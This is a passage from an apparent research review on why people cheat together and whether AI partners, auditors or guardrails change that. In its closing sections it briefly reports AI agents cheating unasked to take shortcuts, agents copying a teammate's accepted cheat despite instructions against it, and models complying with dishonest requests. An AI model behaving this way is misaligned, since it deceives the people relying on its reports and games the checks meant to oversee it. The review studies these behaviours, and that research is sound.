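B players in Jena were more likely to match every report when A reported only sixes. Weisel and Shalvi interpret A's sixes as an invitation to lie. The same link appeared in Nottingham, where 5 of 7 B players with such a partner matched every report, compared with 7 of 33 without one. It was weaker under the other pay rules in Jena (4 of 11 compared with 14 of 109), perhaps because the invitation is easier to recognise when both players stand to gain equally.

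One pair in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment suggests that B can also invite A to cheat. Both players had reported 4 in each of the first five rounds. A then reported another 4, but B reported a 6, giving up a match worth €4 to each of them. Weisel and Shalvi read this as a hint that A should switch to higher numbers.

As in the pooled data, a partner's six also makes a match more valuable, so B may be responding to the money. The link is weaker under the six other pay rules, but that doesn't settle the question, because three of them gave B no financial stake in the number.

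For this explanation to apply to an AI partner, a person would have to read the AI's false report as permission to lie, but they could equally see it as a fault or a setting. In a study by Krügel and colleagues, takers became greedier after seeing a machine's greedy request, which suggests that a machine can set this kind of example. But a 2021 review by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan found that the evidence on whether adults conform to machines was mixed and mostly negative, and none of it concerned moral behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly by showing people a false die report from what they know is an AI and then letting them match it.

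### Someone who might notice

A partner also witnesses the lie, and that embarrassment alone should make people lie less in a team than by themselves. Human teams lie more only because something else outweighs the embarrassment. If people feel less embarrassed in front of a machine, human–AI teams should lie more than human teams.

Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2020), in *Honesty in the digital age*, had people flip coins and report the results for money, either to a person or to an automated system. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, 9% cheated when they reported to a person by video call or chat, and 22% when they reported to a bot. Implausible claims of nine or ten successful flips were more than three times as common with the bot, which suggests that people cared what a person would think of them. In a second experiment, dishonest people preferred to deal with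 the machine.

This is good evidence about lying *to* a machine, but the person in that experiment only received the report. A teammate profits from the lie and has less reason to disapprove. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, the B players lied more than people did alone, even when they met face to face.

Some machines seem to deter cheating as a witness would. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites two experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or a digital avatar than when alone, as long as it signalled that it was aware of the situation, even if it could not intervene. In the paper's own experiment, an auditor might detect a lie and punish it. People cheated about as much with a machine auditor as with a human one when the rules for checking were clear. When the rules were ambiguous, they cheated more with the machine, and reports shifted towards the extremes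 of complete honesty and the maximum lie.

A chatbot that replies to everything a person types may be more like the robot that signals awareness than a bot that only collects coin-flip reports. It could also expose a person's lie, as some Claude models exposed cheating by another program on their team. It is still unknown whether people lie less when they know their AI partner might report them.

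### Dividing the responsibility

When two people produce a lie together, each can feel less responsible for it. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, a computer partner reduced participants' feeling of responsibility about as much as a human partner did, but participants gave their ratings before they knew the outcome.

People seem to judge differently when they look back on a failure. In the four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants read about a two-member team that processed loans and had made a harmful mistake. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the members, one of whom was always human. The figures below give that person's share out of 100.

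| Mistake | Person judged | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | An employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In these comparisons, the share of responsibility participants assigned to the human was 7 to 11 points higher when the partner was an AI, and the gap was slightly larger when the team had falsified clients' financial information. Participants apparently saw the AI as less free to act on its own. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect (5.3 of 12.2 points). But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so their responsibility judgments may have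 influenced their autonomy ratings.

The slider creates a problem because any responsibility a participant doesn't give to the AI goes to the human. Someone who thinks a computer program can't be responsible for anything must move the slider towards the person, even if they don't think the person behaved any worse. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked people to rate their own responsibility directly, which may explain why they found no such shift for the outcome. The loan studies also used imaginary scenarios, weren't preregistered, and were mostly about mistakes, so they provide little evidence of how people would divide responsibility for a lie they had chosen to tell.

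Results differ when real money is at stake. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, with nothing for a carbon-offset charity, and keeping 60 while the charity received 40. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Another 633 people then saw the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The punishers knew whether the advice came from a person or GPT-4 and which option it favoured, but didn't read it.

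| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from GPT-4 | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous, from GPT-4 | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice from a machine was as good an excuse as following a person's. The estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about a third of a point in each direction. But either excuse reduced the average fine only from about 16 points to 13. The selfish option had gained the decision-maker 40 points, so it was still profitable with or without an adviser to blame.

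The same evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI ones when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice (37.8 against 35.7, where 50 meant an equal split). The difference is in the same direction as in the loan studies, but it is only two points and didn't affect how much people were willing to pay to punish. Leib and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. The gap is most likely smaller because everyone knew who had made the selfish choice, so less of the responsibility was open to dispute.

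People may also feel less responsible when the machine leaves them no choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People left with one action felt less responsible than the rest, but the researchers found no differences among people with two, four or six.

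People left with one action could reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. It is unclear whether they blamed the AI instead, because the paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible people thought the AI was, while its results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six options.

An employee who can only approve or reject a finished AI draft is in a similar position, and may feel that a false figure in it isn't hers. If the AI offers two drafts, one of them honest, that excuse should be weaker. This is an extrapolation, since the overseers had no dishonest option. None of these studies shows that people who feel less responsible then lie more.

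### Vague instructions and wilful ignorance

A person can also profit from a lie without asking for it, by naming a goal and leaving the method to someone else. If people value this deniability, they should cheat more when their instructions can be vague. The delegation experiments found this with the dial. Deniability requires only that the machine can turn a vague goal into a false report, so this explanation applies to machine partners at least as well as to human ones.

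But the vaguer methods did not lead more people to delegate, as they should have if people wanted an excuse. Principals also wanted about as much cheating from human agents as from machines, so a machine may offer little more deniability than a human agent does.

Acting through a machine does not seem to make people look better to others either. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an unfair division of money to be even less socially appropriate when a language model acting for a person proposed it than when a human did. Deniability may therefore help people feel better about themselves more than it improves their standing with others.

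Choosing not to check is a related form of deniability, often called wilful ignorance. Karg and colleagues give the example of senior managers at Volkswagen, who chose to ignore the emissions fraud. In their first study, 308 people each reported 20 die rolls to a leader, which was again secretly a program. It usually checked suspicious reports in one half of the game and rarely did in the other. An unchecked report paid both the participant and the leader the reported number, so the leader gained by not checking.

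People lied more when the leader rarely checked. A check in one round halved the odds of a lie in the next, but lying rose quickly once the checks stopped. Participants rated leaders who checked less as more trustworthy, competent and moral, and felt closer to them. In a later game, where a leader could keep any money entrusted to them, participants gave more to leaders who had stopped checking than to those who had started.

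A check halved the pay even when the report was honest, so the higher ratings don't prove that participants admired a willing accomplice. In the second study, which gives better evidence, people caught lying judged the leader more harshly when the lie would have benefited both of them than when it would have hurt the leader. They seem to have taken the check as a refusal to cooperate.

With AI, the positions are often reversed. The AI produces the report, and the person decides whether to check it. A lawyer who suspects that a citation is false and files it anyway is in the leader's position, but Karg and colleagues studied only subordinates, so their results don't show what makes a leader ignore a suspected falsehood. How people behave when they report to an AI supervisor that rarely checks is also untested. They might see the AI as an accomplice or as a badly designed safeguard, and either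 could lead to more lying.

### Loyalty to an accomplice

People in these experiments feel a duty to their partner as well as a duty to be honest. Weisel and Shalvi describe a conflict between telling the truth and collaborating, and *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* (2023) describes a similar one between honesty and the wish to build a reciprocal relationship. On this view, a B player who reports honestly after their partner reports a six lets the partner down and feels bad about it.

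There is little direct evidence that loyalty between partners makes them cheat more. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, people lied more in later rounds, as we would expect if partners were growing loyal, but people working alone in Munich also lied more with repetition. In the first study by Karg and colleagues, people who said they valued loyalty were no more likely to cheat than anyone else. Participants did give extra trust to leaders who had stopped checking, which suggests that cheating together can create a bond but doesn't show that the bond caused the cheating.

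Loyalty should matter less when the partner is a machine. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, the second player knew that the first had already taken a risk on them. In the United States, 75% of second players repaid that trust when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI. The figures in Japan were 66% and 56%, a gap that could be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, guilt after taking advantage of a cooperative AI averaged 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan.

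Low guilt towards machines is often cited as a reason to expect more cheating. In the first study of *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022), 128 people imagined a restaurant bill with an error in their favour. They were less inclined to point out the error when an AI system had produced the bill than when a waitress had. Guilt statistically accounted for the difference, though some participants may have worried that the waitress would have to make up the shortfall.

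But when the machine is an accomplice, guilt towards it encourages cheating. Someone who feels nothing towards an AI will find it easier to cheat the AI, but also easier to ignore its run of sixes and report an honest roll. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan made a similar point in 2021, that muted emotions towards machines can have both good and bad effects. If loyalty is a large part of why human pairs lie, Americans should lie less with an AI partner than with a human one, and the drop should be smaller in Japan. Running the same experiment in both countries could test this.

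### Which explanations apply to machines

| Explanation | Expected effect on lying when an AI replaces a human partner | Closest evidence involving machines |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a teammate | Less, unless a person collects the AI's share | Games about sharing money |
| Invitation to lie | Unknown | Greedier requests after a machine's greedy request |
| Witnesses | More, unless the AI seems aware | Coin flips reported to a bot |
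| Divided responsibility | Little change | Ratings of responsibility, and fines |
| Deniability | Little change | Instructions to human and machine agents |
| Loyalty | Less, perhaps not in Japan | Trust games |

Deniability carries over best to AI partners, because people in experiments on it have used machines to lie. Divided responsibility probably carries over while a person is deciding what to do, but it may reverse after a failure, when observers put more of the blame on the human. The restraining effect of a witness also seems to reverse, since people readily report an unlikely run of luck to a bot when they would be embarrassed to report it to a person. Loyalty and the wish to benefit a teammate should both be weaker motives with an AI, although that prediction comes from games in which nobody lied. No experiment has directly tested the invitation to lie or wilful ignorance towards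 an AI's work.

An AI partner that earns nothing therefore removes some reasons to lie, but it also removes a reason to be honest if it doesn't seem to be watching. The existing experiments can't show which of these effects matters more, because they measured them in different games. The balance could also differ between two people using the same chatbot, if one thinks of it as a colleague and the other thinks of it as a form to fill in.

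## Team designs tested for reducing cheating

A team design can reduce cheating even if nobody knows exactly why the partners lie. Researchers have tried changing who works together, who reports first, what people promise beforehand and who checks the result. Most of these tests used teams of people or people working alone, so applying the results to human–AI teams takes some guesswork.

### Choosing and changing partners

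In *Ethical Free Riding* (2018), Gross, Leib and colleagues had 372 people in Amsterdam play 30 rounds of the dyadic die-roll task, with the dice shown on a screen. Each player received €3 a round plus half the matched number in euros, and the money for any false match came out of a donation to charity. One group kept the same partners throughout, a second had to change partners every three rounds, and a third could choose every three rounds whether to stay with their partners.

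When both partners had lied, they asked for a new partner only 3.5% of the time. Honest people didn't seek out honest partners. First movers who had told the truth asked to leave 46% of the time if the second mover had matched none of their three reports, but only 11% of the time if the second mover had matched all three. Three genuine matches would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time, so these first movers had good reason to suspect a lie. Gross and colleagues call staying with a liar in this way ethical free riding, because the honest partner tells no lies and earns as much as the liar. About 29% of the people who could choose whether to change partners were mostly honest, and nearly two thirds of those were free riders.

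Honest second movers showed no such preference. They had less to gain from a dishonest partner. A first mover who always reports a six raises an honest second mover's expected bonus by 72%, while a second mover who always matches the first mover's report raises an honest first mover's by 503%.

| Result | Same partner | Free choice | Forced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both were honest | 4.6% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
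| Lies that earned the maximum | 38% | 31% | 9% |
| Change in the odds of lying after a partner's lie | +39% | +38% | −8% |
| A pair's earnings from lying, per three rounds | €12.08 | €10.79 | €10.23 |

Forcing people to change partners stopped lies from spreading and made it harder to agree on sixes. But people who changed partners earned only about 15% less than those who kept the same partner, and the differences in earnings were not significant (p = 0.17). The two conditions with changing partners had just eight independent sessions each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of that size.

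According to Gross and colleagues, the United Nations already requires staff to rotate, and the European Commission lets employees choose whether to. But rotation separates colleagues who work well together. The experiment couldn't measure this drawback because its pairs had no honest work to improve at.

Another approach is to select team members who tend to follow rules. Gross and De Dreu (2020), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, first asked people to sort 30 balls into two buckets. The rule was to use the blue bucket, although a ball earned 5 cents there and 10 cents in the yellow one. The instructions gave no reason for the rule. About two weeks later, 118 of these people played the dyadic die-roll task in pairs. Two people who had mostly followed the rule reported matches in 37% of rounds, mixed pairs in 42%, and two rule breakers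 in 58%. Even the pairs of rule followers reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would. The scores of 15.7% and 40.7% in the pooled analysis come from this experiment.

Another experiment put 168 people in groups of four whose members took turns playing with one another. Groups of four rule breakers reported matches in 64% of rounds, compared with 50% for groups of three rule breakers and one rule follower. Replacing one member of an all-follower group with a rule breaker made almost no difference (37% and 38%).

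Some of the drop from 64% to 50% would have happened without any influence between group members. One rule follower in a group of four is in half of the pairs in every round. If those pairs reported matches at a rate halfway between the two kinds of uniform group, about 50%, and the other pairs stayed at 64%, the average would be 57%. Influence would then have to explain only about half of the drop. Rule breakers reported fewer matches even with each other when a rule follower was in the group, which is some direct evidence of influence.

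Both honesty and dishonesty can spread. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule following*, an experiment with 7,033 online workers, seeing other people break a rule led more participants to break it, although most still complied. Employers would also have difficulty screening for rule followers. Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that their rule followers may only have wanted to please the experimenter, and job applicants have even more reason to look obedient.

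### Who reports first

Rilke, Danilov and colleagues (2021), in *When leading by example leads to less corrupt collaboration*, compared groups that reported simultaneously with groups in which one person reported first. In the repeated version, three people each rolled a die and earned money only if all three reports matched. A first mover reduced dishonesty when groups played repeatedly, but not when they played once. Rilke and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the first mover's concern about looking dishonest.

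The rules of the game may be another reason. People who report at the same time can't copy each other, so the easiest way to match every time is for everyone to report a six. With a first mover, the others can match any number, so the group can make money even if its leader is honest. Some of the honest leaders may therefore have been free riders, like the first movers in Amsterdam. A manager who reports honestly but never asks why the team's figures match so well would also score well on this measure.

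### Promises, monitors and penalties

Beck, Bühren and colleagues (2020), in *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?*, used variants of the Zurich die-roll task and found that pairs lied at least as much as individuals, even when one member was assigned to monitor the other. Participants hardly lied, however, when they had nothing to gain themselves. This fits the fixed-wage results from Jena and suggests that what a monitor earns from a lie matters more than the monitoring role itself.

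Beck and colleagues also tested an honesty oath, and later researchers cite their study among those in which a promise made beforehand reduced cheating. The clearest figures come from people working alone. In *Honesty Pledges for the Behavioral Regulation of Dishonesty*, 1,158 people did a task in which some could exaggerate how many problems they had solved:

| Condition | Problems reported as solved |
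|---|---|
| Control group | 28% |
| Self-report | 60% |
| Self-report with a pledge | 49% |
| Self-report with a pledge and a fine | 38% |

If the control group shows what people could really solve, the pledge removed about a third of the exaggeration, and the pledge and fine together removed more than two thirds. Reminders during the task had no further effect. The fine didn't weaken the pledge, though it could have, because people sometimes treat a fine as a price they can pay.

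The wording and timing of a promise may matter, but the evidence is mixed. Many Co-Authors' *Living #24* notes that studies have found differences between certifying before the task and not certifying at all, but not between certifying before and certifying after. Kristal and colleagues (2020) found that just signing a statement on a form, whether at the top or bottom, did not reduce cheating in laboratory tasks. Oaths are still well established in business, and IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the Dutch banker's oath as an example. Much less is known about oaths in groups, where a person who takes the promise seriously may have a partner who doesn't.

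Penalties can also apply to a whole team. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual* describes an online tax game with more than 700 people in the UK, some working alone and others sharing rewards in a group. The groups were no more dishonest than individuals, probably because their members couldn't communicate. The risk of punishment reduced cheating, and punishing the whole group reduced it more than punishing only the person who cheated. However, group punishment also penalizes honest members for someone else's lie, and if members could talk, it might give them a reason to help hide the lie.

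### Machines as checkers

Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated more when they reported coin flips to a bot than to a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites a similar result by Biener and Waeber (2024), whose participants were more honest with a human than with a chatbot. In both experiments, the machine only received the report and couldn't catch anyone. The auditor experiment tested how people behave when the machine can catch them cheating.

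In the experiment, 170 students in Paderborn, Germany, each drew a numbered card from an urn and reported the number. One student per session won €15 for every point reported, up to €90. The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards were 2s. The researchers counted the remaining cards and found that nobody had drawn anything higher than a 2, so every report above 2 was a lie.

The winner then faced a possible check. Higher reports were more likely to prompt one, and bigger exaggerations were more likely to bring a penalty if a check took place. For a student who had drawn a 2, each extra point added ten percentage points to the overall chance of a penalty, which reduced the prize to €15. An honest winner received €30. A winner who had claimed a 6 could expect

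0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60.

Even with the checks and penalties, lying still paid on average. A person carried out the check for some students, and a computer program did so for others. Half of the students knew the rules for checks and penalties, while the rest knew only that the person or program would decide. The rules were the same in every case.

| Auditor | Rules | Honest | Partial lie | Maximum lie |
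|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Known | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine | Known | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person | Unknown | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine | Unknown | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the size of the lies did. With a machine auditor, liars added an average of 2.4 points when they knew the rules and 3.7 when they didn't (p < 0.001). When the rules were unknown, liars added more points with a machine auditor than with a human one (3.7 against 3.1, p = 0.04), but this comparison included only 22 and 17 liars. The evidence for telling people how a machine will check them is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing the machine with a person.

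Publishing the rules didn't stop the lying, since about half of the students still lied. The experiment also had no group without an auditor, so it can't show how much cheating either kind of auditor prevented. The machine was a simple program, and an experimenter still looked at the winner's card. People might expect more discretion from an AI system that can ask questions and weigh explanations.

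Outside the laboratory, closer software tracking doesn't always go with better behaviour. The same paper cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who found that Uber drivers took profitable detours more often than taxi drivers during surge pricing, although Uber tracked its drivers more closely. The two groups also differ in pay and working conditions, so this doesn't show that tracking caused the detours.

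### What carries over to a team with an AI

A company can't easily rotate an AI the way it rotates staff. Much of the benefit of rotation in Amsterdam came from breaking up partnerships before they could settle into reporting sixes. The nearest equivalent may be starting a new conversation, because in Vaid's experiments with teams of AI agents, cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when the agent stayed in the same conversation. Changing the model could also help, but only if the employer chooses the replacement. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could keep switching models until one complied, much as the liars in Amsterdam did with people. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents.

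An AI that refuses to lie might play the role of the rule follower in a human group. Honest advice from an AI did not reduce lying in the experiments by Leib and colleagues, but a partner that won't report a false match also removes the payment for it. None of the experiments described so far tested whether people become more honest in their other work after working with such an AI, or stop using it.

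Oaths and group fines still depend on the human member. An AI can't pay a fine, so a group fine falls only on the human. The closest thing to an oath for a model is a general reminder about honesty, which was among the weaker guardrails in the delegation experiments.

The next table covers six more specific measures. "Untested" means that no study described so far tested the measure's effect on cheating in human–AI or all-human teams.

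| Measure | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay for whoever approves the work | Tested only with people | Player B's fixed wage in Jena and Nottingham |
| The machine corrects the person, not the reverse | Tested with AI | An algorithm in a game about taking money |
| Instructions that must state the action | Tested with AI | Delegated die-roll reports |
| Prohibitions written for the task | Tested with AI | Bans added to prompts for four language models |
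| A named person who signs | Untested | Pledges by people working alone |
| Disclosure of AI use | Untested | Labels on AI-written advice |

"Tested with AI" covers some very simple systems, and none of these tests used a current chatbot as a teammate.

Fixed pay has a good chance of reducing cheating in human–AI teams too, because an approver has less reason to lie for an AI that earns nothing than for a human partner. But fixed pay doesn't reward the approver for checking carefully. A bored approver may let false figures through without meaning to deceive anyone, and one with no stake in the team's success may hold up good work. The die-roll experiments couldn't detect these problems because player B had nothing to check.

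In experiments by Krügel and colleagues, having the machine correct the person worked better than having the person correct the machine, because people exploited a greedy algorithm they were supposed to restrain. The auditor experiment suggests that people should also know the rules the machine applies. It did not test the effect of false alarms, because honest winners always received the full prize.

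False alarms can outnumber correct ones when most people are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 expense claims are false, and that a checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 45 false claims and about 48 honest ones. If the company treats every flag as proof, it accuses more honest employees than dishonest ones. If a person reviews the flags, that person makes the final decision and may approve the flagged claims without much scrutiny.

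Checks can also damage working relationships. In experiments by Karg and colleagues, participants trusted leaders less when those leaders checked more. If a machine did the checking, employees might resent the manager less, but they could just as well blame the manager for installing it.

Requiring people to state exactly what the AI should report has the most direct support. In the delegation experiments, far more people were honest when they had to do this than when they set a dial. It is less convenient, though, and while people can write an instruction for each of the six faces of a die, nobody could write a full list for a market analysis. A company could still require it where employees gain from lying, for instance by making them type in the sales figure instead of asking the AI for "a strong quarter". Some people will still enter a false figure, as some did in the experiments.

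Task-specific prohibitions were the most effective guardrail against people's dishonest requests, at least in models from 2023 and 2024. They seem less reliable at stopping an AI from cheating unasked when it has its own reason to take a shortcut. Instructions against cheating did little to stop the agents studied by Guo and colleagues, or most of Vaid's GPT-5.6 Luna agents once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

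Someone also has to write a new prohibition for every task. A ban on misreporting die rolls doesn't cover tax returns, and a ban on changing reported figures could stop an accountant from correcting a real error. Broad wording saves work but is more likely to block legitimate requests. Narrow wording leaves gaps, which the company has to keep looking for as employees find new uses for the system.

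A named signer would at least make it harder to blame the AI afterwards. But lawyers already sign what they file, and courts keep finding invented citations, though we don't know how many more there would be without signatures. A signature is also a poor safeguard if the signer can't realistically refuse. In the drone experiment, people whose system left them only one action felt less responsible for the outcome. An employee who receives a finished report five minutes before the deadline is in much the same position. Signing would be a better safeguard if the employee had time to check the sources and permission to send the report back.

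Telling people that an AI wrote their advice did not protect them from dishonest advice. Telling a client or a teacher that an AI helped with the work might still be useful, because they would know what to check, but whether it makes the author more honest is untested. Disclosure may also lose the author some goodwill. In the games run by Dvorak and colleagues, people were less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT would decide for their partner, but not when they were unsure. A disclosure rule can therefore disadvantage those who obey it, and an employer who wants honest answers about AI use would have to make sure that nobody is penalised for admitting to permitted help.
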